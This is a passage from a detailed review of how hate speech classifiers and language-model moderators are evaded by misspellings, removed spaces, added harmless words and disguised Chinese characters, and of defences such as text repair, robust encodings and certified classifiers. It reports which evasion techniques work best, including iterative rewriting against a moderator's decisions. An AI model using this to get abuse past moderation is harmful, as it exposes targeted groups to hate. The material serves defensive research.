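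The F1 of 0.165 that Wunderlin measured for Perspective after removing spaces is misleading. Gröndahl and colleagues edited only hateful texts, but Wunderlin edited all texts, so false alarms also lowered F1. Without spaces, more than 1,500 texts got the same score, 0.702, just above the threshold of 0.65, so Perspective was flagging most texts regardless of content. A classifier that flagged all 2,550 texts, 213 of them hateful, would have a precision of 0.084, a recall of 1 and a similar F1 of 0.154.

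For most German texts, removing the spaces didn't evade Perspective at all. Adding "Liebe" lowered the score of about 1,600 texts by 0.6 to 0.7, and the cluster at 0.702 moved to 0.071. Gröndahl and colleagues had added "love" in case a model flagged unreadable text, and here the word had a much larger effect than the small change in F1 suggests. Perspective also gave 0.071 to 1,155 of the leetspeak texts and 1,655 of those with a space between every two letters. Wunderlin thinks this score is a default value, which would work much like an unknown token.

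The combined attack had become weaker against Perspective in English. Wunderlin resubmitted the nine sentences from 2017 with their spaces removed and "love" added, and they scored between 0.36 and 0.64 for toxicity. Only two scored below 0.5, compared with all nine in 2018.

In another small test, leetspeak in three key words lowered the score of one hateful German sentence from 0.951 to 0.609, and leetspeak throughout the sentence lowered it to 0.331. A single sentence is weak evidence, but a much larger study of Chinese text later found the same pattern.

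### Letter edits on a newer English service

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated a 2025 study of attacks on hate speech classifiers and added the September 2024 version of omni-moderation, the model behind OpenAI's current moderation service. They started with 120 hateful texts written by language models and used DeepWordBug to misspell the most influential words. The attack succeeded on 71.1 percent of the texts from the original study and 66.7 percent of a new sample. DeepWordBug had usually done worse against BERT and RoBERTa, but those tests used human-written texts and different thresholds.

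The new sample is a better guide to how often the attacks succeed, because the original study chose its texts with a threshold of 0.055 for OpenAI's previous model but judged the attacks with a threshold of 0.37. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as successful evasions of that model before anyone had edited them. Across the attacks on the two classifiers that the team could compare directly, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on the new sample.

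Becker and colleagues report that 80 percent of DeepWordBug's successful edits were still as hateful as the originals. If that rate holds for the new sample, about 53 percent of its texts got past omni-moderation with their meaning intact. The estimate is rough because the team manually checked only about 10 texts per attack.

The newer model resisted most of the attacks slightly better than its predecessor, and success rates differed by about 5 points on average. It improved most against a program that replaces words with similar ones but is not allowed to change the name of the targeted group. That program's success rate fell by 13 points. Without the restriction, the program succeeded slightly more often against the newer model than against the older one. Becker and colleagues point out that some of the unrestricted edits changed which group was attacked, so the moderator may have been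 right to allow the edited text.

### What is different about Chinese

Several of the largest tests of language models as moderators use Chinese, which offers more ways to disguise a word than English does. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace one with another that sounds the same. Many are also made up of simpler characters, so a writer can split one by writing its parts side by side. The result can be two ordinary characters with unrelated meanings, unlike the fragments of a split English word, such as "id" and "iot", which mean little. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the English edit of removing them has no direct counterpart.

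Models can also recover noisy Chinese text more easily than noisy English text. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the same noise into a Chinese translation of the math problems, Qwen3-30B solved more of them than in English. They suggest that each Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, so there is less noise for the same amount of meaning. Success rates in one language therefore don't reliably predict those in the other.

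Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine language models on about 2,500 toxic texts disguised in eight ways. Each disguise changed 28 percent of the characters on average. Four people rated the readability of the disguised texts from 1 to 5, and the team dropped any rated below 3. With instructions in Chinese, the models caught an average of 86 percent of the original texts and 71 percent of the disguised ones.

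The type of disguise mattered more than the average suggests. The models caught only 51 percent of the texts in which characters were replaced with others that sound the same. When the team replaced simplified characters with their traditional forms, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, the models caught 90 percent, slightly more than without disguise. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 81 to 94 percent. An unusual spelling can evidently make a model more likely to flag a text if it still recognizes the words.

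GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on the language of the instructions. The model caught 73 percent of the disguised texts with instructions in Chinese and 44 percent with instructions in English. The rates for undisguised texts were much closer, at 81 and 77 percent.

Yang and colleagues then tried to teach the models about the disguises. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, performed with 10 examples in its instructions or after further training on 10 examples.

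| Measure | No examples | 10 in the instructions | 10 in further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split characters caught | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Abbreviated words caught | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Emoji substitutes caught | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 3% | 4% | 31% |

Further training caught nearly every disguised text but also made the model flag almost a third of the harmless ones. Examples in the instructions caused few extra false alarms. Even then, native speakers who checked the model's answers found it had misread 30 to 73 percent of the disguises, depending on the type. It had often learned to treat a disguise as a sign of harmful text without learning what the disguised words meant.

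### Changing key words, their surroundings, or both

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers labelled each of 980 Chinese texts as hostile toward a group, otherwise abusive, benign, or too unclear to judge, and marked the key words that decide the label, such as an insult or the name of the targeted group.

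The team then altered characters in the key words, in the surrounding text, or in both. They either wrote a character as its separate parts or replaced some of those parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people shown 572 altered characters without context identified the original 99 percent of the time, so the edits were easy to read, at least one character at a time. The team instructed each model to copy the text, restore the intended message and only then choose a label. This let the models try to write out a clean version first, which had helped on the math problems.

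Each of the 176,916 paired tests compared a model's decision on an edited text with its decision on the original. The models retained 75.7 percent of their correct decisions. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7. The table shows the results by which part of the text the team changed.

| Part changed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions retained |
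|---|---|---|
| Key words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Surroundings | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All tests | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Changing key words reduced the models' accuracy more than changing the surrounding text. Adjusting for the number of changed characters narrowed the gap only from 2.0 to 1.8 points, so that number explains little of it. But changes to the surrounding text alone still turned 18.4 percent of the models' correct decisions into wrong ones, so hate speech can evade the models even when the insult itself is unchanged.

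Whether the two sets of changes compound depends on the measure. Changing both parts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, more than the 6.5-point sum of the separate drops. However, the models retained 68.3 percent of their correct decisions, less than with either part changed alone (77.3 and 81.6 percent) but more than the 63.1 percent expected if the two sets had worked independently (0.773 × 0.816).

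The columns differ because a drop in accuracy is a net figure. An edit makes some correct decisions wrong and some wrong decisions correct. The paper's results for each label imply that the models classified 50.3 percent of the unedited texts correctly, which is enough to calculate the two effects separately. The table gives each effect as a percentage of all tests.

| Part changed | Correct decisions lost | Wrong decisions corrected | Net drop |
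|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | 11.4 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Surroundings | 9.3 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| The two rows above, added | 20.7 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Both | 15.9 | 7.4 | 8.5 |

Changing both parts together turned fewer correct decisions into wrong ones than the two separate changes did in total. The net drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops only because each edit alone also corrected about 7 points of wrong decisions, and the combination corrected no more than that. Adding the separate drops subtracts these corrections twice. The 8.5 points are therefore not good evidence that changes to the key words and changes to the surrounding text strengthen each other.

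The excess is even larger for missed harmful texts. The miss rate rose by 12.5 points when the team changed both parts. The three groups had equal numbers of tests and an average rise of 6.1 points, so the rises from changing each part alone can add up to only about 5.8. That sum is also a net figure, because a partial disguise can lead a model to catch a harmful text it had missed. Changing either part alone raised false alarms by about 5 points, while the overall average implies that changing both raised them by only about 4. Perhaps changing one part makes a text look suspicious, while changing both makes it harder to understand but no more suspicious. Whatever their cause, the extra misses help people evade detection.

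The individual models also differed on a smaller set of 157 texts, which have equal numbers of characters to change in the key words and the surroundings. When the models received these as text with symbols from other scripts, six of the 12 retained fewer of their originally correct decisions than expected if the effects were independent, and six retained more. Most of the shortfalls were under 4 percentage points and could be due to chance, since each model had only about 100 such decisions. GPT-5.4 mini was the exception, retaining 48 percent instead of the expected 59.

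All of these results concern the same kind of edit in two parts of a message. Changing both parts also changes about twice as many characters. The study therefore shows the effect of disguising more of a message, but it can't show whether typos, spacing changes and added words work better together.

The models' resistance varied widely. On the same 157 texts, with both parts split into components, Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 98 percent of its correct decisions and Intern-S1-Pro, a large Chinese model, retained 52 percent. With symbols from other scripts, Gemini retained 92 percent and Intern-S1-Pro 43 percent. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures describe moderation around mid-2026.

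Warning the models that a text might contain disguised characters raised retention by only 1 to 1.5 points on average. Giving the models a picture of the text raised retention from 76.2 to 80.7 percent for symbols from other scripts, probably because a picture preserves the visual resemblance that a tokenizer discards. But it lowered retention from 83.6 to 78.1 percent for characters split into parts. Only 10 of the 12 models accept pictures, so the comparison is approximate.

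The written steps show where the models went wrong. In 25 percent of the tests on edited texts, a model failed to copy the text accurately, and in another 12 percent it copied the text but failed to restore the message. In 33 percent it restored the message well enough but still chose the wrong label. The edits didn't cause all of these wrong labels, since the models were also wrong about half of the unedited texts. The annotators' labels are also debatable. Before the annotators discussed them, their agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

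Wang and colleagues edited each text by fixed rules, without using the moderator's decisions. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rewrite harmful Chinese texts over 12 rounds in response to a moderator's decisions. They counted a success only if another check found the harmful meaning still recognizable. The rewritten texts got past seven leading models in 80.3 percent of cases overall and 62.5 percent for abusive content.

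## Defences against one kind of edit and against several

A site can repair a message before classifying it, train its classifier on edited text, or choose a model that small edits affect less. Most of these defences work well against one kind of edit and poorly against another, so an evader who can use several kinds has an advantage. Defences also change how a classifier treats ordinary comments, which far outnumber disguised abuse on most sites.

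### Three layers of letter repair

Le and colleagues tested their three repair programs by adding them one at a time, first the one for accents, then the one for lookalike characters, and finally the spell-checker NeuSpell. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four attacks on RoBERTa, averaged over the three collections of abusive text.

| Attack | No repair | Accents | Accents and lookalikes | Accents, lookalikes and spelling |
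|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 100 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | 44 | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| TextBugger | 79 | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| ANTHRO | 85 | 85 | 87 | 84 |

Removing accents cut VIPER's success rate from nearly 100 percent to between 5 and 17 percent, depending on the collection. Replacing lookalike characters did the same to DeepWordBug, which in this test mostly used lookalikes instead of ordinary typos. Neither defence had much effect on TextBugger or ANTHRO. Even with all three defences in place, TextBugger succeeded on 66.3 percent of texts and ANTHRO on 73.7 percent, on average across BERT and RoBERTa.

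The spell-checker NeuSpell worked better against TextBugger than against ANTHRO. Le and colleagues explain that TextBugger and spell-checkers use similar fixed rules, such as swapping two letters or replacing one with its neighbor on the keyboard, while people misspell words in more varied ways. Capitals may also affect how well NeuSpell works. It lowered ANTHRO's success rate from 75 to 63 percent on BERT, which ignores capitals in this test. On RoBERTa, ANTHRO can fool the classifier by changing only the capitals, and a spell-checker can't correct this because the spelling is unchanged. Converting every message to lowercase would undo that edit.

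Extra repairs can also do slight harm. VIPER's success rate against BERT ranged from 1 to 13 percent without the three programs and from 4 to 17 percent with all of them. The increase may be due to chance, but a spell-checker can replace an unfamiliar insult with a more common word.

An older defense looks only for insults. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano put a filter in front of Perspective. The filter searches each message for anything close to an insult on its list, allowing for lookalike symbols, inserted punctuation and repeated letters, and restores the normal spelling of any match.

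The pair took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and made 1,000 disguised versions of each. With about half the letters of each insult altered, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. The filter brought the average back to within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments, and the largest gap was 0.15. With nearly every letter altered, the largest gap after filtering was 0.26. Scoring a comment took about twice as long with the filter.

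This test favoured the filter, because the filter's list of insults came from the same 24 comments. The researchers also left swapped letters, as in "idoit", to future work. They tested the filter's repairs only on toxic comments, so the results don't show how often it would find an insult in a harmless comment.

### The order of repairs

A site that uses several repair programs should replace lookalike characters first, because the later programs may not recognize them. The program that Bast and colleagues built to restore spaces, for example, recognizes only the 200 most common characters and replaces all others with one placeholder.

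Spell-checkers rely on correct spacing, so they can make mistakes even when only some spaces are in the wrong place. Given "Mqr ymay have k i ssecl John", the best spell-checker in the study produced "Mqr may have k i secl John". After the team's program repaired the spaces, the same spell-checker produced "Mary may have kissed John".

Repairing the spaces before spell-checking helps less when the letters are badly damaged. On scanned research papers, Google's spell-checker corrected 13.5 percent of misspelled words by itself and 18.4 percent after the spaces were repaired. Even with perfect spacing, it corrected only 19.9 percent. An evader can't damage a message that badly without losing readers too, but the result shows that a spell-checker may still miss most misspellings after the spaces are repaired.

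Running a space-repair program on every message is risky because most messages don't need it. In one of the study's test sets, about a tenth of the words were misspelled, but 86.9 percent of the sentences already had correct spacing. The table shows how many sentences had correct spacing after each program processed them.

| Program | Sentences with correct spacing |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| Wordsegment, an open-source program | 32.0% |
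| Method based on counts of words and word pairs | 68.6% |
| Google's spell-checker | 90.6% |
| Bast and colleagues' best program | 98.3% |

Wordsegment and the word-pair method ignore the existing spaces, so they damaged more sentences than they fixed. The team's program avoids this by using the existing spaces as evidence, but it is fairly slow, taking about half a second for a 200-character comment on the team's hardware.

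### Codes shared by a word and its misspellings

A program can give a word and its misspellings the same code instead of correcting the misspellings, so that the classifier can't tell them apart. *Robust Encodings* (2020) does this by sorting the vocabulary into groups and giving each group one code.

Different words can have the same misspelling. For example, dropping one letter can turn either "hate" or "have" into "hae". A program that puts both words in one group will handle "hae" consistently, but the classifier then can't distinguish "I hate you" from "I have you". If the program puts them in separate groups, it may assign "hae" to the wrong one. *Robust Encodings* therefore tries to balance large groups, which resist typos, with small ones, which keep words distinct.

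Le and colleagues' sound-based network uses the same idea. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for this network and three versions of BERT: one with no added defense, one with the three repair programs, and one retrained on misspelled text. The pool attack chooses between ANTHRO's and TextBugger's misspellings for each word.

| Defense | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | Pool, toxic comments | Pool, cyberbullying |
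|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 71 | 82 | 88 |
| Three repair programs | 65 | 60 | 85 | 84 |
| Sound-based network | 14 | 15 | 86 | 92 |
| Adversarial training | 41 | 35 | 72 | 67 |

The sound-based network was by far the best defense against ANTHRO alone, cutting its success rate to 2 percent on the hate speech collection. But it did slightly worse against the pool than BERT with no added defense. A site that tested it only on misspellings that preserve a word's sound would greatly overestimate its protection.

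Adversarial training was the best defence against the pool, though the attack still succeeded on about two-thirds or more of the texts. The training misspellings came from different texts than the ones ANTHRO draws on, which made the test harder than the one by Gröndahl and colleagues, who used the same editing programs to train and attack their models.

The retrained model was also better at detecting toxic comments with misspellings that were not designed to fool it. When the team replaced 25 percent of the words in toxic comments with real misspellings, Perspective's detection rate fell from 95 to 90 percent, and with 50 percent replaced, it fell to 82 percent. The retrained model's rate stayed about the same.

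Removing spaces should defeat both kinds of code, because each code stands for one word. "Youareanidiot" would get a single code that probably never appeared in the classifier's training data. Added harmless words keep their normal codes, so the codes don't protect against them either.

### Reading bytes

Perspective's byte-level model has no fixed vocabulary. At each position in a message, it scores blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, then combines them, giving more weight to blocks with higher scores. It learns this scoring during training, so it can pick out useful word pieces. A misspelling changes some of the blocks but never produces an unknown token.

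When Lees and colleagues tested the model on disguised comments, they changed only letters, so its good results don't show how it handles missing spaces or added words. A model that reads bytes should handle missing spaces better than a word-based one, since most of the blocks of bytes inside each word stay intact. But it has no obvious advantage against the addition of correctly spelled harmless words, which was the most effective edit against the character-based models from 2018.

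On ordinary English comments sent to Perspective, the byte-level model had a slightly lower AUC than a version of BERT that the team had adapted to online comments (0.977 compared with 0.982). Averaged over 12 languages, the byte-level model did much better, at 0.919 compared with 0.840.

### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

Defences that do well against known attacks may still fail against a new one. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that are mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer for a particular text as long as an attacker makes no more than a certain number of edits.

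Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count the characters that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. They calculate the most that one such edit can change the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the next-best one. If that amount is G, the number of edits the classifier can certainly withstand is

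guaranteed edits = margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.5 and a G of 1, no two edits can change the answer, but three might.

The team trained a network to sort news by topic, and it was right on 74.8 percent of unedited texts. They proved that it would stay right after any single edit on 38.8 percent of texts, and after any two on 13.9 percent. The proof method underestimates how well the network resists edits. When the team tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, the network stayed right after every one on 62.1 percent of texts.

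Limiting the network's sensitivity to obtain the guarantee also lowered accuracy on sentences from film reviews, from 86–89 percent with ordinary training to 63–67 percent. The guarantee was harder to obtain for short texts than for long ones, which is a disadvantage for moderating comments. The method also doesn't work for transformers.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can show that a limited number of edits won't change a text's label. It makes many copies of the text, deletes tokens from each at random, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose it deletes each token with a probability of 90 percent, and 95 percent of the copies of a hateful message are labelled "hateful". If an evader replaces five tokens, all five are deleted from 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the copies, which are then no different from copies of the original. Only the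 other 41 percent of votes can change, so "hateful" keeps at least 95 − 41 = 54 percent and still wins. If the evader replaces six tokens, 47 percent of the votes can change, and "hateful" may lose.

A guarantee of this kind covers combinations of edits as well as single ones, which is an advantage over defences aimed at one kind of edit. In the example, an evader who changes three tokens with typos and adds two harmless words has made five edits, and the classifier's answer still can't change.

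However, two of the simplest attacks exceed the limit. Removing every space from a 20-word tweet takes 19 character deletions, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues could seldom guarantee robustness to even two. An earlier version of the voting method, *CERT-ED* (2024), counts tokens instead of characters, but removing the spaces can change most of the tokens in a message. Adding 10 harmless words, the fewest Gröndahl and colleagues used, takes at least 10 insertions. All 10 would disappear from only 35 percent of the copies, so up to 65 percent of the votes could change.

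Random deletion can also remove all of a short message. With a deletion rate of 90 percent, nothing would remain of "I hate you" in 73 percent of the copies. Huang and colleagues therefore delete a larger share of tokens from long texts than from short ones. Compared with using the same rate for all texts, this increased the average number of guaranteed edits by more than half and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percent. They tested the method on reviews, spam and news, where texts are often much longer than a typical insult. It also takes a lot of computation, since they classified 1,000 copies of each text to get one answer and 4,000 more to calculate the guarantee.

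One problem with counting edits is that a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not" from "You are not an idiot" turns it into an insult. No classifier can label both sentences correctly and also guarantee that their labels stay the same when one word is added or deleted.

### Switching off part of a network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a network that an attack exploits. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognize toxic comments, then switched off each network's 144 attention heads one at a time. On the comments where the attack succeeded, it had reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to almost zero, and switching off a single head raised that accuracy by 70.4 percentage points.

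The attack used the network's internals to replace whole words, such as "observations" with "terms" in an insult, so that result does not apply directly to typos, spacing changes or added words.

It also has little to do with evasion, because most of the comments in the test were harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic. The pair repeated the test with two heads switched off and different proportions of toxic comments.

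| Share of toxic comments | Gain on attacked comments (points) | Loss on unedited comments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

These figures imply that switching off the two heads corrected about 97 percent of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that had evaded detection. They also imply that the share of unedited toxic comments that the network missed rose by about 41 percentage points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads act as detectors of toxic text, which fits this pattern, since the network flags fewer comments as toxic without them.

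The defence reportedly lowers accuracy on ordinary comments by at most 0.6 points. But only 7.9 percent of those comments were toxic, so a classifier can lose much of its ability to detect abuse with little loss of accuracy.

The defense did recover some toxic texts in a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, about 13 percent for BERT and 40 percent for RoBERTa by the same calculation. Switching off heads might therefore help against evasion on some data, but the 70.4 points are not evidence of that.

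### The cost to people who spell differently

Many people use unusual spellings without trying to evade a classifier. They write in a dialect, make mistakes in a second language, or stretch a word for fun. A spell-checker may treat all of these as errors to correct.

In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce such mistakes by considering the surrounding words. Their program lists the dictionary words closest to a misspelling, then picks the one whose meaning best fits the words around it. It corrected 84 percent of the misspellings the team had put into toxic comments, while three other spell-checkers corrected 32 to 71 percent.

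The benefit was much smaller on real tweets. On 571 tweets with misspellings, correcting the spelling raised a classifier's F1 from 0.623 to 0.660 for racist tweets but lowered it from 0.701 to 0.692 for sexist ones. The program had changed "nsw", probably short for New South Wales, to "new", and an abusive abbreviation to "keys", which hid the abuse from the classifier. The team had already added common slang from the training tweets to the dictionary, but slang changes too quickly for any list to be complete.

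Repairing spaces carries a similar risk. Bast and colleagues found that their program struggled most with compound words, names and foreign words, so it would probably alter more of the text of people who mix languages or mention people and places with less familiar names.

Retraining can cause false alarms too. If a developer adds misspelled copies of only the hateful texts to the training data, the classifier may learn that misspelling itself is a sign of hate. Gröndahl and colleagues avoided this by adding edited copies of all the texts. But the further training that taught GPT-4o-mini to recognize disguised Chinese also made it flag almost a third of harmless texts.

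When Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained RoBERTa on a mixture of normal and attacked comments, its accuracy on unedited comments fell from 94.5 to 83.6 percent. Missing every toxic comment would account for fewer than half of its errors, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 9 percent of the harmless comments. The same kind of retraining caused no loss of accuracy on the machine-written statements, so the loss depends heavily on the data.

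A more robust model can also be fairer to some writers. On comments that mixed languages, Perspective's byte-level model had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the older service, although the older service didn't support all the languages involved. But the new model still associated some groups with toxicity. For certain Japanese and Korean words for gay people, it rated harmless sentences containing the word as more toxic than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

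None of these teams reports false alarms separately for people who write in a dialect or a second language, so the effect on them is unknown. Even a small increase in false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are hateful and 20 of those are disguised. If a repair program helps the classifier catch 10 more of the disguised comments but also makes it flag another 1 percent of the harmless ones, the site wrongly flags 99 more comments.

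A site could limit the damage by scoring each message before and after repair. If the original scores above the threshold, the site treats it as it normally would, so a bad correction can't hide an insult the classifier had already caught. If only the repaired version scores above it, the site can send the message to a human moderator instead of blocking it automatically.
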